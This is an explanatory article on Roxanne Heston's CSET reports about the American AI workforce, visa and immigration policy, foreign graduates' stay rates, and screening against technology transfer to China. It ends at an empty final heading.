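# Roxanne Heston's Research on AI Talent and Security

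## Who is Roxanne Heston, and which work is hers?

Roxanne Heston is a policy researcher who co-wrote three reports about the people who build artificial intelligence and where they work. She wrote them at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, and later advised the US State Department on AI policy. Two of the reports, from September 2019, cover the American AI workforce and the immigration rules that much of it depends on. The third, from December 2020, maps where large American technology companies do their AI research.

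The reports belong to a debate about skilled labour and national power. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) argues that the algorithms, computing hardware and data needed for an AI system are useless without skilled people to work with them. Many such people in the United States came from abroad, often from India or China, and often as students first and employees later. A change in visa rules could therefore change how much AI research the country could do. American officials also worried that students, employees and overseas company labs might carry know-how to rival states, above all China. Policy researchers call this technology transfer, a term that covers legal routes as well as theft. Tightening borders to stop it may drive away researchers the country needs, and much of what Heston and her co-authors wrote is about that trade-off.

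### Education and career

Heston studied economics at Tulane University in New Orleans on a full scholarship and graduated with honours. According to CSET's profile, she was also an Altman Scholar there, in international studies and business, and a member of the honour society Omicron Delta Kappa. Before joining CSET, she assisted with research for Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, and for Ben Buchanan, who writes on cybersecurity and AI. She also assisted the Center for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at Oxford.

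Heston was a research analyst at CSET. According to *Roxanne Heston*, a short Federation of American Scientists biography from that period, she was also studying for a master's degree in Georgetown's Security Studies Program. She later completed the degree. She was probably among CSET's early staff, since it opened in January 2019 and her name is on two reports from that September.

By December 2020 she had moved into government. In the acknowledgements to *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity*, Heston and Zwetsloot (2020) wrote that she was on detail (a temporary loan of staff) to the State Department, as an AI policy adviser in the Office of the Science and Technology Adviser. She had finished her part of the paper before she started there. Heston and Zwetsloot also noted that the views were their own and not necessarily the government's, so the paper is not evidence of State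 Department policy or of the advice she gave there.

CSET called the post "Department of State CSET Fellow". Its profile of her describes the fellowship in the past tense and lists no later job, and the latest publication it lists is from December 2020.

### CSET, the Future of Humanity Institute and GovAI

CSET is part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. Its founders wanted it to study how emerging technologies affect security, give policymakers nonpartisan analysis, and train future officials and analysts. They devoted its first two years to AI and advanced computing, and all three of Heston's reports date from that period. This partly explains why the reports are short documents for officials and legislators, with recommendations or policy implications, and why the 2019 pair also set out what CSET planned to study next.

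GovAI, by contrast, began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. The institute's *FHI Final Report* describes a multidisciplinary group that drew on fields including philosophy, computer science and mathematics. The institute studied what it called "big-picture questions for human civilization" and tried to shield its researchers from ordinary academic pressures. It closed in 2024.

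GovAI worked on a narrower problem, how governments and companies should make decisions about AI. According to its annual report for 2024, this work began in 2016 and consists of producing analysis for the institutions that make these decisions and training people to supply the expertise they lack. GovAI has continued to operate after its parent organisation closed. According to its report for 2025, people from its programmes went on that year to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, and it planned a larger presence in Washington. When Heston assisted its research, GovAI was a much younger organisation in a field with few established careers.

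### Her credit on each report

The credits differ from one report to the next. The title page of *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* lists Remco Zwetsloot as the author and Heston and Zachary Arnold as "contributing authors", a distinction that is lost in citations that run the three names together. The report, subtitled *A Policy and Research Agenda*, summarizes public information about AI talent, sets out priorities for policymakers, and lists questions that researchers had not yet answered.

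Heston is listed second of four authors on *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, after Arnold and before Zwetsloot and Tina Huang. Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019) called the paper a preliminary assessment. It uses data from government agencies and background discussions with people in AI and immigration to describe the visa routes open to AI workers, then proposes reforms. Oschinski (2025) cited a work by Arnold, Heston and Zwetsloot in a response to a US government request for information on AI.

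Heston is first author of *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity*, and Zwetsloot is the only other author. It is her only report built mainly on new data, which the two released with the paper. The subject came from the workforce agenda published fifteen months earlier, in which Zwetsloot and colleagues asked how much access to talent matters when companies choose sites for AI labs, and whether a larger supply of talent at home would slow the move abroad. The paper's list of labs is current as of October 2019, a month after the agenda came out, so work on an answer started early.

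The title pages give no further detail about who did what. The first author has usually done the largest share of the work, which would make the company study the closest to a Heston project, but the order of names is weak evidence about who wrote a given passage or favoured a given proposal. Each report's findings and recommendations belong to everyone named on it. Zwetsloot is the only other person named on all three reports.

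CSET published other reports on the subject in this period, including *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States* (December 2019). The report's figures often bear on the same questions as Heston's work, but CSET does not list it among her publications, and no listed credit connects her to it. Axios credited the analysis to Zwetsloot in *A threat to American AI talent* (2019), and CSET quotes only him in its summary. The report draws on career data for 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates and on 43,000 immigration records, which is much more evidence about foreign graduates than either of the September 2019 papers had.

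### Military AI and AI safety

Heston's earlier work for Danzig, Buchanan and GovAI exposed her to the military use of AI and to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through accident or misuse. Her own reports barely cover either subject, and the record shows no published position of hers on them. Her biographies at CSET and FAS describe the earlier work as research assistance but don't link it to any particular book or paper.

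Danzig set out his own view in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report he wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the year before CSET opened. He argued that military superiority is not the same as security. He accepted the US military's reasons for pursuing better technology than its opponents have, partly because superiority deters attack. But deterrence works on people who intend harm and does not prevent accidents. Technologies such as AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems are complex, opaque and new, and they interact with one another. Danzig expected them to produce accidents, sabotage and unplanned effects, and that sometimes the American security establishment "will lose control of what it creates".

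Danzig argued that proliferation makes this worse. Other countries nearly always acquire a new technology soon after its inventors do, and they may spend less on safety and set lower standards. As the number of systems grows, so do the ways they can interact. He therefore expected progress towards superiority to raise the risk of losing control, by an amount that no one can reliably estimate. He also doubted the standard reassurance that a human will stay "in the loop" of any operation, and thought the benefit of having one there was small and shrinking.

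Based on this diagnosis, he recommends that the military plan for the consequences of accidents with some of the energy it now gives to planning for attacks. Designers should build systems from the start to fail less badly and recover faster, because insecure digital networks show how hard it is to add control after everyone depends on a technology. His hardest recommendation is that the United States also work with its opponents on their safety, through reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties. A pathogen or an AI system that another country releases by accident could do as much damage in America as one released at home.

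The two 2019 CSET reports start from a different premise. Arnold and colleagues wanted to maintain "America's AI advantage", and Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote of maintaining US leadership in the field. Danzig's argument is compatible with that aim, but on his account a country that recruits more researchers and extends its lead also exposes itself to more accidents, unless it puts some of those researchers to work on control. Neither report discusses that risk. The difference is not evidence that Heston changed her mind, since assisting a scholar's research does not commit anyone to the conclusions.

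Buchanan worked closer to day-to-day government. A speaker introducing him in The Cipher Brief (2024) recalled his time at Harvard's Belfer Center around 2016 and thought a paper from those years, "Machine Learning for Policymakers", still held up well. He later joined the White House, where the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, 2023) listed him as assistant director for cybersecurity and AI. By late 2024 he was in the Office of the White House Chief of Staff.

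The Oxford research of the period ranged more widely. The Future of Humanity Institute's publications include a survey of American attitudes to AI by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who led GovAI. They also include a paper by Toby Shevlane and Dafoe on whether publishing AI research reduces misuse or aids it, and a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and many others, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In the workforce agenda, Zwetsloot and colleagues complained that AI researchers and companies often do not realise that foreign governments and intelligence services may target their work. In an endnote, they cited the Brundage report as an example of efforts to make researchers aware of the security side. The citation links Heston's Oxford connections to her CSET work, but only weakly, because the report was well known and any of the three contributors could have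 added the endnote.

In the company study, Heston and Zwetsloot discussed military questions mainly to explain why they did the research. They noted that in 2019 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had described Google's work in China as "indirectly benefiting the Chinese military", and that Google and Microsoft disputed such claims. They did not try to settle the dispute, but argued that nobody could weigh the benefits and risks of research abroad without first knowing where the companies did it.

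*Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* directly addresses safety in just two sentences. Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote that the United States needs ample talent, in government and in companies, to anticipate and defend against AI applications that could pose risks to society. They added that shortages of AI talent "have already delayed this work". Their concern about harmful uses of AI is quite different from Danzig's worry about systems that slip out of their owners' control.

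The evidence for the delay is slight. The only source is a December 2018 *Wired* article about the Pentagon's attempts to win over AI experts from Silicon Valley, and the report does not identify the delayed projects or give the length of any delay. The mechanism is still plausible, because companies were paying their best AI researchers very high salaries, and a government department that cannot match them will fill its posts slowly or leave them empty.

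Zwetsloot and colleagues proposed that federal agencies take stock of the AI applications they hoped to use and the skills they lacked, and that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, count the government's AI experts and open AI positions. They also suggested asking AI students and practitioners what kinds of project and employment terms would attract them. They thought pay might not be the deciding factor for everyone, because a survey by Kaggle, an online platform for data scientists, had found that many of its users cared a good deal about the impact of their work, and because government could offer hard problems and large datasets.

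## Did the United States have too few AI workers, and did foreign graduates stay?

Zwetsloot and colleagues saw the government's trouble hiring AI specialists as part of a national shortage. In *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, they argued that American employers wanted far more people with AI skills than they could find, that the country relied heavily on people born abroad, and that its lead in attracting them was becoming less secure. They recommended immigration reform for the short term and education for the long term.

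### The evidence for a shortage

Most of the evidence came from job sites. On Monster.com, listings for many AI skills grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2017, and demand for skills in deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, grew more than thirtyfold. On Indeed, AI postings more than doubled between 2015 and 2018, while searches for such jobs grew slowly. Glassdoor's chief economist expected demand to exceed supply for at least another five years. Pay was also high, with a median salary of $110,000 among American respondents to Kaggle's survey. Top people in company labs earned several times that, even in entry-level jobs.

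These figures show that demand was rising fast, which doesn't necessarily mean there was a shortage. If hardly any employers asked for deep learning in 2015, a thirtyfold rise could still mean a modest number of jobs. A high salary may simply be the going rate for a rare skill. Pay that keeps rising faster than it does elsewhere would be better evidence of a shortage. Only the Indeed comparison included any measure of supply. Zwetsloot and colleagues acknowledged in an endnote that economists dispute whether the country lacks scientists and engineers in general. They knew of no expert on the sector who doubted the gap in AI, but within two years other researchers at CSET doubted it.

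### Who counts as an AI worker?

The size of the shortage was unclear because there was no agreed definition of an AI worker. Zwetsloot and colleagues compared three estimates of the global workforce. Element AI, a Canadian company, counted about 22,000 PhD-educated people able to work on AI research, and thought only a quarter of them could help turn research into a working application. The research institute of the Chinese company Tencent counted roughly 300,000 researchers and practitioners. Diffbot, an American AI firm, counted over 700,000 people skilled in machine learning.

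The estimates differ mostly because they define AI workers differently. Element AI tried to count people who could advance the field, while the two larger counts seem to include people with only basic machine learning or software skills. The data also had gaps. Element AI relied on LinkedIn, which few people in China use, and Diffbot also covered China poorly. Counts based on conference papers miss many company employees, who have less reason to publish. Who counts as an AI worker also changes over time, since tools such as Google's TensorFlow automated parts of the work and let companies hire ordinary software engineers for it. Zwetsloot and colleagues occasionally used figures for graduate students in computer science and computer engineering instead, reasoning that people with graduate degrees in those fields filled most of the important roles and that the data on them were more reliable.

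CSET later used a much wider definition. In *U.S. AI Workforce*, Gehlhaus, Koslosky and colleagues (2021) put the American AI workforce at 14 million people in 2019, or 9 percent of everyone employed. According to Murdick, in *The U.S. AI Workforce*, the definition covered 54 occupations, some of them non-technical, because CSET thought that safe AI systems need both technical and non-technical workers. The definition is useful for planning education, but it includes everyone in an occupation whether or not they work on AI.

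In April 2026 CSET replaced it with a definition based on what people do. An AI development job must contribute directly to building AI systems and require specialised AI knowledge. A project manager on an AI development team counts, but an administrator of cloud databases does not. Many other researchers instead count any job advertisement that lists even one AI skill, which includes jobs that only involve using AI tools.

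Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, applied the new definition to 484.6 million American job postings. Experts labelled about a thousand by hand, and the researchers then wrote more than 60 rules, some of them prompts to language models, to label 50,000 more. They used these labelled postings to train a statistical classifier, which sorted the rest. To estimate the number of workers, they assumed that AI's share of the postings in each occupation matched its share of the workers in that occupation. They estimated that there were about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, compared with nearly 28 million under the old definition.

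The smaller number is a better estimate of how many people build AI, but it is still rough. It assumes that AI jobs make up the same share of existing jobs as of new postings. Nobody has tested this for AI jobs, and in a growing field their share of new postings may be higher. The final test of the classifier used only 108 postings, including 45 for AI development jobs. Such jobs are under 1 percent of the real market, so the test is a poor measure of how many ordinary jobs the classifier wrongly counted among hundreds of millions of postings.

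### Workers born abroad and crowded universities

The evidence for reliance on foreign talent is firmer, though it describes computing more than AI. Zwetsloot and colleagues reported that, among computer scientists working in the United States, 51 percent of those with master's degrees and 59 percent of those with PhDs were born abroad. In 2017, foreign students on temporary status made up 62 percent of PhD students and about 70 percent of master's students in computing fields.

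About half of the foreign-born teaching and research staff in computer science and engineering at American universities had become citizens, so a change in visa rules would directly affect far fewer than the 59 percent of the country's computer scientists with PhDs who were born abroad. But it would affect most of the students, who are the future supply.

Zwetsloot and colleagues also claimed that foreign workers were not displacing Americans. They cited interviews in which executives said demand was so great that they would hire both a qualified American and a qualified foreigner. But executives benefit from a larger pool of applicants, and the claim depends on the shortage being real. If there were enough qualified Americans for a given kind of job, adding foreign workers could hold down pay or make those jobs harder to get.

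Part of the shortage arose because American universities, which attracted many of these people in the first place, did not have room for everyone who wanted the training. Berkeley's doctoral programme in electrical engineering and computer science received 341 applications in 2008 and more than 2,500 in 2017, while its entering class grew from 10 to 38. Applications per place therefore rose from about 34 to about 66. One person can apply to many universities, so the number of would-be students rose by less than the number of applications. But the total number of computer science PhD students nationwide barely grew between 2007 and 2017, which suggests that Berkeley was not unusual.

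Universities lacked teachers partly because companies were hiring them away. Median industry salaries for computer science PhDs were nearly double those in academia, and companies also had larger datasets and more computing power. The share of deep learning papers with an author at a company rose from about zero in 2006 to 40 percent in 2014. Companies had little reason to replace the lost teaching with their own training, because a newly trained employee could leave for a competitor.

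The evidence of foreign competition was mixed. From 2014 to 2018, the number of Chinese universities in the world's top 15 for AI rose from one to four, but the number of American ones fell only from nine to eight. International enrolment in American graduate engineering programmes fell 10 percent two years in a row, while in computer science it rose 2 percent and then 6 percent. More worryingly, 59 percent of colleges in 2018 had lost admitted students to third countries, up from 19 percent in 2016.

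### Proposals and open questions

Alongside immigration reform, Zwetsloot and colleagues proposed help for universities, schools and employers. Universities would get more computing power and data, perhaps through subsidised cloud services or access to government datasets. Congress would fund earlier computer science classes in schools and training for the teachers, and schools would treat the subject as equal to chemistry or biology. Companies could deduct spending on AI training from their taxes, as they do spending on equipment, which would offset some of the risk of losing the people they train. The group also suggested extending a proposed staff exchange between the government and cybersecurity companies to cover AI.

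They gave no costs for these ideas and no estimate of how many workers each would add. Some of those estimates appear instead in the research agenda, which asks, for example, how many more students universities could train if they had more money for faculty. The agenda had five priorities:

- mapping where AI workers and AI research are
- finding out which immigration reforms would help most
- working out what universities and businesses need in order to do more research and training
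- assessing whether AI knowledge was passing from the United States to other countries, and what could be done about it
- studying how the government could train, recruit and keep AI staff

One intended reader was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up to advise on AI and national defence. CSET reportedly gave it a version of the report in March 2019, the month the commission began work. The published report cites articles from as late as July, so the two versions must differ. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was also a commissioner.

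The commission's recommendations resemble CSET's. In NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019), the commissioners called talent the most valuable resource in AI, because people create and manage all the others. They wanted to train more Americans and to "continue to attract the world's best minds". NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) has a section called "Strengthen the AI Workforce". Talent was also one of four pillars of the commission's final report in March 2021, according to CSET's *Blueprints for Action on AI*. The resemblance is only weak evidence that CSET influenced the commission, since many people in Washington were making the same case and the commission consulted widely.

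### Was there a general shortage?

Legislators soon began to turn the commission's ideas into bills. In *The reality of America's AI talent shortages*, published in The Hill, Diana Gehlhaus of CSET objected that such proposals assumed a shortage despite little data showing one. In an April 2021 CSET brief, she and Ilya Rahkovsky had examined whether employment and wages in five occupations moved as they would if employers could not find enough workers.

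The United States probably had too few computer and information research scientists. Their employment grew by 73 percent between 2015 and 2019 and their average wages by 27 percent, and training new ones takes years. Software developers and data scientists were also in demand, but supply seemed to respond, as computer science and engineering became the fastest-growing undergraduate majors. Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky found no evidence of a gap for project managers and user experience designers. In CSET's news summary of the brief, *AI hiring is hard but that doesn’t mean there’s a skills gap*, the MIT economist David Autor similarly thought that most AI tools don't take years to learn and that a scramble for talent is normal in any hot new field.

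Gehlhaus also distinguished a shortage of skills from a local shortage, in which one employer or region can't fill its jobs. An organisation that pays below the market rate or recruits badly will have unfilled jobs even if there are plenty of qualified people. That may describe the Pentagon's difficulty better than a national shortage of AI experts does.

Zwetsloot and colleagues disagree with the later brief less than they seem to. Their figures on graduate degrees cover people close to the research scientists for whom the brief found a likely gap. Their job-site figures cover a much larger group, and the brief found little sign of a gap for most of it. The evidence therefore supports a shortage of advanced researchers, but a shortage of AI workers in general is doubtful. Even the shortage of researchers is uncertain, because the federal category of research scientist includes people who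 don't work on AI.

More recent evidence on pay supports the same conclusion. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that labour made up 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing the most advanced models. It also cited a survey in which AI professionals' salaries rose by 10 to 13 percent between 2021 and 2022, though consumer prices rose by about 8 percent over the same period. In *Strengthening America's AI Workforce*, Oschinski (2025) still described a "persistent shortfall" of highly skilled AI professionals, but he supported this with the wage and employment figures from 2015 to 2019.

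AI systems now write much of the code at leading technology companies, which could reduce the need for some developers, but demand for people who build AI has not obviously fallen yet. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita counted 331,445 postings for AI development jobs in 2025, about 0.8 percent of all American postings that year. The share dipped in 2023 and has risen since 2024. They did not measure how AI-written code affects hiring, and a posting does not show whether the employer filled the job or ever meant to.

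Official statistics can't yet settle the question. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that changes in standard labour statistics are hard to attribute to AI because so many different workplaces are adopting it at once. A fall in junior programming jobs, for instance, could be due to AI, high interest rates or over-hiring a few years earlier.

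### Did foreign graduates stay?

Zwetsloot and colleagues reported that about 75 percent of foreign students who earned American PhDs in computer science and engineering stayed for at least ten years, as did about 85 percent of those from India and China. The figures cover people who graduated in 2005 and 2010 and do not separate AI from the rest of computing.

*Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, which CSET published three months later, tested this more directly. Zwetsloot and his co-authors on that report followed the careers of AI PhD graduates. About 90 percent of the international graduates took a first job in the United States, and more than 80 percent stayed for at least five years. The rate was above 90 percent for students from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and about 75 percent for Europeans. Of the few who left, under a fifth went to China. The researchers found no recent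 decline, though many people at the time believed there had been one.

That is good evidence for the retention claim as it applies to PhDs. But a stay rate covers only people who came to the United States and finished a degree. It doesn't count foreign students who decide not to apply, so it could rise even while the number of foreign researchers falls. It also lags, because a five-year rate measured in 2019 describes people who graduated by 2014.

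A larger gap in the data is that no government survey tracked where international master's graduates went. American universities were producing about 44,000 of them a year in AI-related fields, and only 3,000 PhDs. Zwetsloot, in *Is the U.S. losing top tech talent and global competitiveness?*, suggested that the National Science Foundation extend its surveys of PhD graduates to include master's graduates. Oschinski reported a less encouraging figure covering all degrees. The share of foreign students who ask for another immigration status after finishing a degree has fallen by more than 30 percent since 2007. More graduates may be leaving, or they may be putting off the request because student visas let them work for longer.

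Even foreign graduates who stay may not do the work they are best at. CSET found that more than 40 percent of American AI PhDs who went into the private sector worked at small companies, compared with less than 20 percent of international ones. Zwetsloot and his co-authors blamed immigration obstacles, which are greatest for people who want to found or join a startup.

The most recent test concerns Chinese researchers, whose return to China would matter most to American officials. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 people who had completed their first degrees in China, worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere. That is a high share to have stayed through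 visa restrictions, the pandemic and a series of prosecutions of Chinese scientists. However, the sample is small and covers people who were already successful in the United States.

Stay rates weight every graduate equally, so they don't show that some of the few who left were influential. Yang Zhilin, for example, earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American startups now use.

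Sheehan and Zhuang were more worried about whether researchers would come to the United States. In their data, 56 percent of the 2019 NeurIPS authors who had been undergraduates in China were at American institutions. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of all sampled authors who came from China rose from 29 percent to nearly half, while the share working at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent. More Chinese researchers were staying in China, though the 2022 study did not report the proportion.

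## What did the authors want to change in immigration and security policy?

Visa law partly determines whether foreign researchers come to the United States and how long they stay. In *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, Arnold and colleagues argued that the law in 2019 was driving these researchers away. They asked Congress to admit more AI workers and federal agencies to narrow security checks that covered whole nationalities or fields of study.

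### From student visa to green card

One of their examples is an Indian citizen with a recent Stanford PhD in machine learning and a well-paid job at Microsoft. This engineer would probably have entered on an F-1 student visa. The government does not limit the number of F-1 visas, and in 2019 students could stay until they finished their studies, including any further degrees.

After graduating, the engineer could work under Optional Practical Training (OPT), an extension of the student visa. Most graduates get one year, but those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) get up to three. OPT has no cap and requires less of employers than other work programmes. Approvals rose from about 80,000 in 2008 to more than 276,000 in 2017.

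To stay longer, the engineer needed an employer to apply for an H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. The law allowed 85,000 new H-1B workers a year and reserved 20,000 of those places for people with a master's degree or higher from an American university. Universities and some non-profits were exempt from the cap. Companies applied for far more places than were available each year, so the government held a lottery. One large technology employer reported winning only 50 to 60 percent of the time, even though most of its applicants qualified for the reserved places.

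OPT gave STEM graduates up to three tries at the visa lottery. If the draws were independent and the odds stayed the same, three tries would raise a 50 percent chance of winning to about 88 percent, and a 60 percent chance to about 94 percent. The real odds varied from year to year.

The win rate comes from a declaration in a lawsuit over whether OPT was legal. According to the declaration, Intel was using OPT in late 2018 to keep more than a thousand employees who had lost that year's lottery. Intel also estimated that without OPT it could hire only 30 percent of the highly skilled graduates it was hiring. That estimated loss is bigger than the lottery odds alone would cause, and Intel had an interest in keeping the programme.

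An H-1B lasts three years, and the holder can renew it once. People waiting for a green card, which gives permanent residence, can get further one-year extensions. The law allowed about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for workers' spouses and children. In 2017 family members took 54 percent of the cards in the three main categories for workers. Citizens of any one country could receive no more than 7 percent of the year's employment and family green cards combined, whatever the country's population. Europeans could usually apply at once and most Chinese citizens after several years, but an Indian engineer might have to wait decades.

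The engineer could lose their place in the queue by changing jobs during the wait. Security clearances and many federal jobs require citizenship, which usually takes another five years after the green card. The queue therefore also kept skilled people out of defence work.

Arnold and colleagues estimated that 10,000 to 15,000 people with significant AI skills entered OPT each year, while several thousand received H-1Bs and a few thousand received green cards. They based these figures partly on a poll of experts, so only the rough proportions are useful.

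### More visas, or different ones?

Arnold and colleagues wanted Congress to exempt AI researchers, technologists, entrepreneurs and graduates of the best American AI programmes from the H-1B and green card caps. Alternatively, Congress could create new visas for AI and other emerging technologies, or raise the caps for everyone. They also wanted Congress to abolish the 7 percent limit on green cards for each country. That would help Indian applicants most, but without extra green cards it would lengthen the wait for people from other countries.

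An exemption for AI workers would need a legal definition of AI work, and researchers had not agreed on one. Such special treatment had precedents, since fashion models and citizens of Australia and Singapore already had their own visa categories. But Zwetsloot and colleagues warned that government lists of favoured skills often fall behind a fast-changing field, whereas employers know which workers they need.

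Company founders had no dedicated visa and had to apply in categories meant for other people. Startups also struggled to hire, because few could afford immigration lawyers or wait months for a lottery. Arnold and colleagues cited a study from Cornell and the University of California, San Diego, in which foreign PhDs who needed a work visa applied to startups and received offers at the same rate as Americans, but were 56 percent less likely to work in one. Arnold and colleagues wanted the government to implement the International Entrepreneur Rule, a 2017 regulation that would let many foreign founders stay and build their companies.

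They asked the government to abandon any plan to restrict OPT, defend the program in court, and avoid limiting student visas to a fixed number of years. If agencies would not protect OPT, they wanted Congress to write it into law. Other proposals needed only new guidance. The immigration service could interpret "extraordinary ability", the standard for one uncapped visa, broadly enough to cover more AI specialists. It could also let AI workers apply for green cards without an employer's sponsorship, though Arnold and colleagues acknowledged that the caps would still limit how many received one.

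Some critics of the system preferred to keep the total number of immigrants the same and move places from relatives and refugees to skilled workers. Arnold and colleagues thought the quotas were too low for this to free up enough places, and skilled workers would find the country less attractive if they could not bring their families. They also pointed out that many people admitted for reasons other than their skills are highly educated. In 2015, about 47 percent of people who got green cards through family ties or the diversity lottery (a draw for people from countries that send few immigrants) had been to college, compared with 29 percent of US-born Americans. Google co-founder Sergey Brin arrived as a child refugee.

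The college figures show that family immigration brings in many educated people, but a system that selected for skill would probably bring in more. Arnold and colleagues accepted that some kinds of reallocation would help. Reserving places for AI workers would help directly, and favouring better-paid jobs would help indirectly because AI employers pay more. Arnold and colleagues based their preference for higher totals on what is best for the AI sector, and did not weigh the other effects of higher immigration, which much of the political argument is about.

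### Outsourcing and wages

Critics of the H-1B programme, including the public policy scholar Ron Hira, argue that it helps companies replace Americans with cheaper workers. Some large companies had replaced entire IT departments with H-1B workers, and the programme's biggest users had long been staffing firms that paid relatively little.

Arnold and colleagues replied that these firms were a small part of the picture. Companies with active AI programmes hired more than 34,000 H-1B workers between 2015 and 2018. On average, they paid these workers more than other H-1B employers did and sponsored more of them for green cards, which suggests they wanted long-term staff.

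This is a good answer to the claim that AI companies use H-1Bs as staffing firms do, but a weaker defence of the programme as a whole. The government approved about 108,000 new H-1B petitions in 2017, and if other years were similar, the AI companies accounted for only about 8 percent of the total. The pay comparison is also between employers rather than between H-1B workers and Americans doing the same job, which is the comparison that matters for wages.

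Arnold and colleagues complained that H-1B workers find it hard to change jobs. This gives the critics another argument, because an employee who cannot easily leave has less power to ask for a rise. But Arnold and colleagues also cited reviews of research on skilled immigration that found little or mixed evidence that it displaces American workers and few signs that it lowers their pay. Making it easier to change employers would address part of the wage objection without reducing the number of visas.

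### Does broad screening prevent technology transfer?

Arnold and colleagues agreed that technology theft was a serious threat, above all from China, and that foreign nationals were sometimes responsible. But they thought immigration policy was too imprecise a way to address it. By 2019 agencies were interviewing far more applicants in person and had restricted travel and shortened visas for Chinese students in certain fields. Applicants also reported longer delays in the security review that several agencies jointly conduct before the State Department issues some visas.

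The paper's evidence that these checks did harm is mostly individual cases and complaints. Officials refused visas to researchers due to speak at or take part in AI and cryptography conferences. A Chinese doctoral student at MIT reportedly had to suspend research because they could not re-enter the country. Ian Goodfellow, a leading machine learning researcher, said his collaborators' visa problems were one of the biggest obstacles to their work. Fewer new foreign students were enrolling overall, but Arnold and colleagues noted that the data did not yet show a decline among PhD students in AI. The checks clearly hurt some researchers, but it is less clear that they had reduced the number working in the United States.

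The benefits were even harder to see, because checks on entire nationalities have to find a few people among hundreds of thousands, and most of those few may not have done anything yet. Arnold and colleagues quoted Nicholas Eftimiades, a veteran of American intelligence, who doubted that screening could predict what someone would later do. He thought that few scholars arrive planning to steal technology, much of which "has, quite likely, yet to be invented". He also thought that fewer than 1 percent of the 360,000 Chinese students and scholars in the country were involved in theft.

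Arnold and colleagues acknowledged that having only public information limited their argument. They could not conclude that screening was ineffective overall, because many security measures are secret and the public record would look much the same whether those measures worked or not. They did not know whether agencies even kept useful records of the results.

Zwetsloot and colleagues recommended that Congress and the executive branch review the existing checks, with deadlines for the agencies involved and more scientifically trained staff. They wanted most of the effort against theft to go into investigation, prosecution and cybersecurity, and they also favoured screening foreign investment. They would restrict the visas of entire national groups only as a last resort, partly because companies unable to hire foreign researchers at home might move the work abroad.

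The case for tighter screening is serious. One percent of 360,000 is still 3,600 people, and a single well-placed employee can copy research that cost a company billions of dollars. Prosecution usually begins after the information has been stolen. Information security depends on universities and companies that may not know they are targets. Even someone with no plan to steal may come under pressure later, particularly if they have family in China, where a 2017 law requires citizens to assist the intelligence services. If the possible loss is large enough, turning away many innocent applicants could be worth it.

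But an entry check cannot detect pressure that begins years after arrival. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. American prosecutors say he began copying its AI secrets in 2022 and was secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The case shows that prosecution can come late, but better monitoring inside Google would have been more likely to stop him than a longer visa interview. Screening makes the most sense when it looks for facts that officials can check, such as earlier work for a military laboratory.

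### Chinese talent programmes

Chinese talent programmes are a harder case, because they recruit people openly and much of what they do is legal. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008. Typically a Chinese university or company finds a researcher abroad and supports their application to the government. Successful applicants receive a salary and research money, and often housing or a laboratory. Some move to China permanently, while others keep their foreign jobs and spend part of each year in China.

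American officials worry most about part-time recruits who hide the arrangement. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, had a contract offering him up to $50,000 a month and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan. In 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to the government about the arrangement and of tax offences. Prosecutors did not charge him with stealing technology. Visa screening would not have caught him because he was an American citizen.

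The 2019 reports cover China's talent programmes only briefly. Zwetsloot and colleagues described them mainly as competition for workers, alongside new visa schemes in Canada, Britain and France. They also noted that Baidu, a Chinese technology company, had opened laboratories in the West partly to recruit people for China. Arnold and colleagues referred readers to work by William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also of CSET, for a fuller account of how China obtains AI technology. Emily Weinstein later compiled the *Chinese Talent Program Tracker*, CSET's public catalogue of the programmes. Heston is not an author of the tracker or of Hannas and Chang's work.

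American visa policy can make it easier for China to recruit talent. Arnold and colleagues quoted a 2018 newspaper interview with a Chinese engineer who had two degrees from Carnegie Mellon and worked for a 3D printing company in Hunan. The engineer expected American restrictions to send more students home with what they had learned.

Prosecution can also drive people away. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to charges against academics for failing to disclose ties to China. Several of those cases failed, including one against the MIT engineer Gang Chen, and the department ended the campaign in 2022 after complaints of bias. Zwetsloot and colleagues had warned that even targeted measures could discriminate or appear to. A law passed later in 2022 was closer to what they wanted. It required agencies that fund research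 to bar the people they support from foreign talent programmes with harmful terms, such as a duty to hand over intellectual property.

### What became of the proposals?

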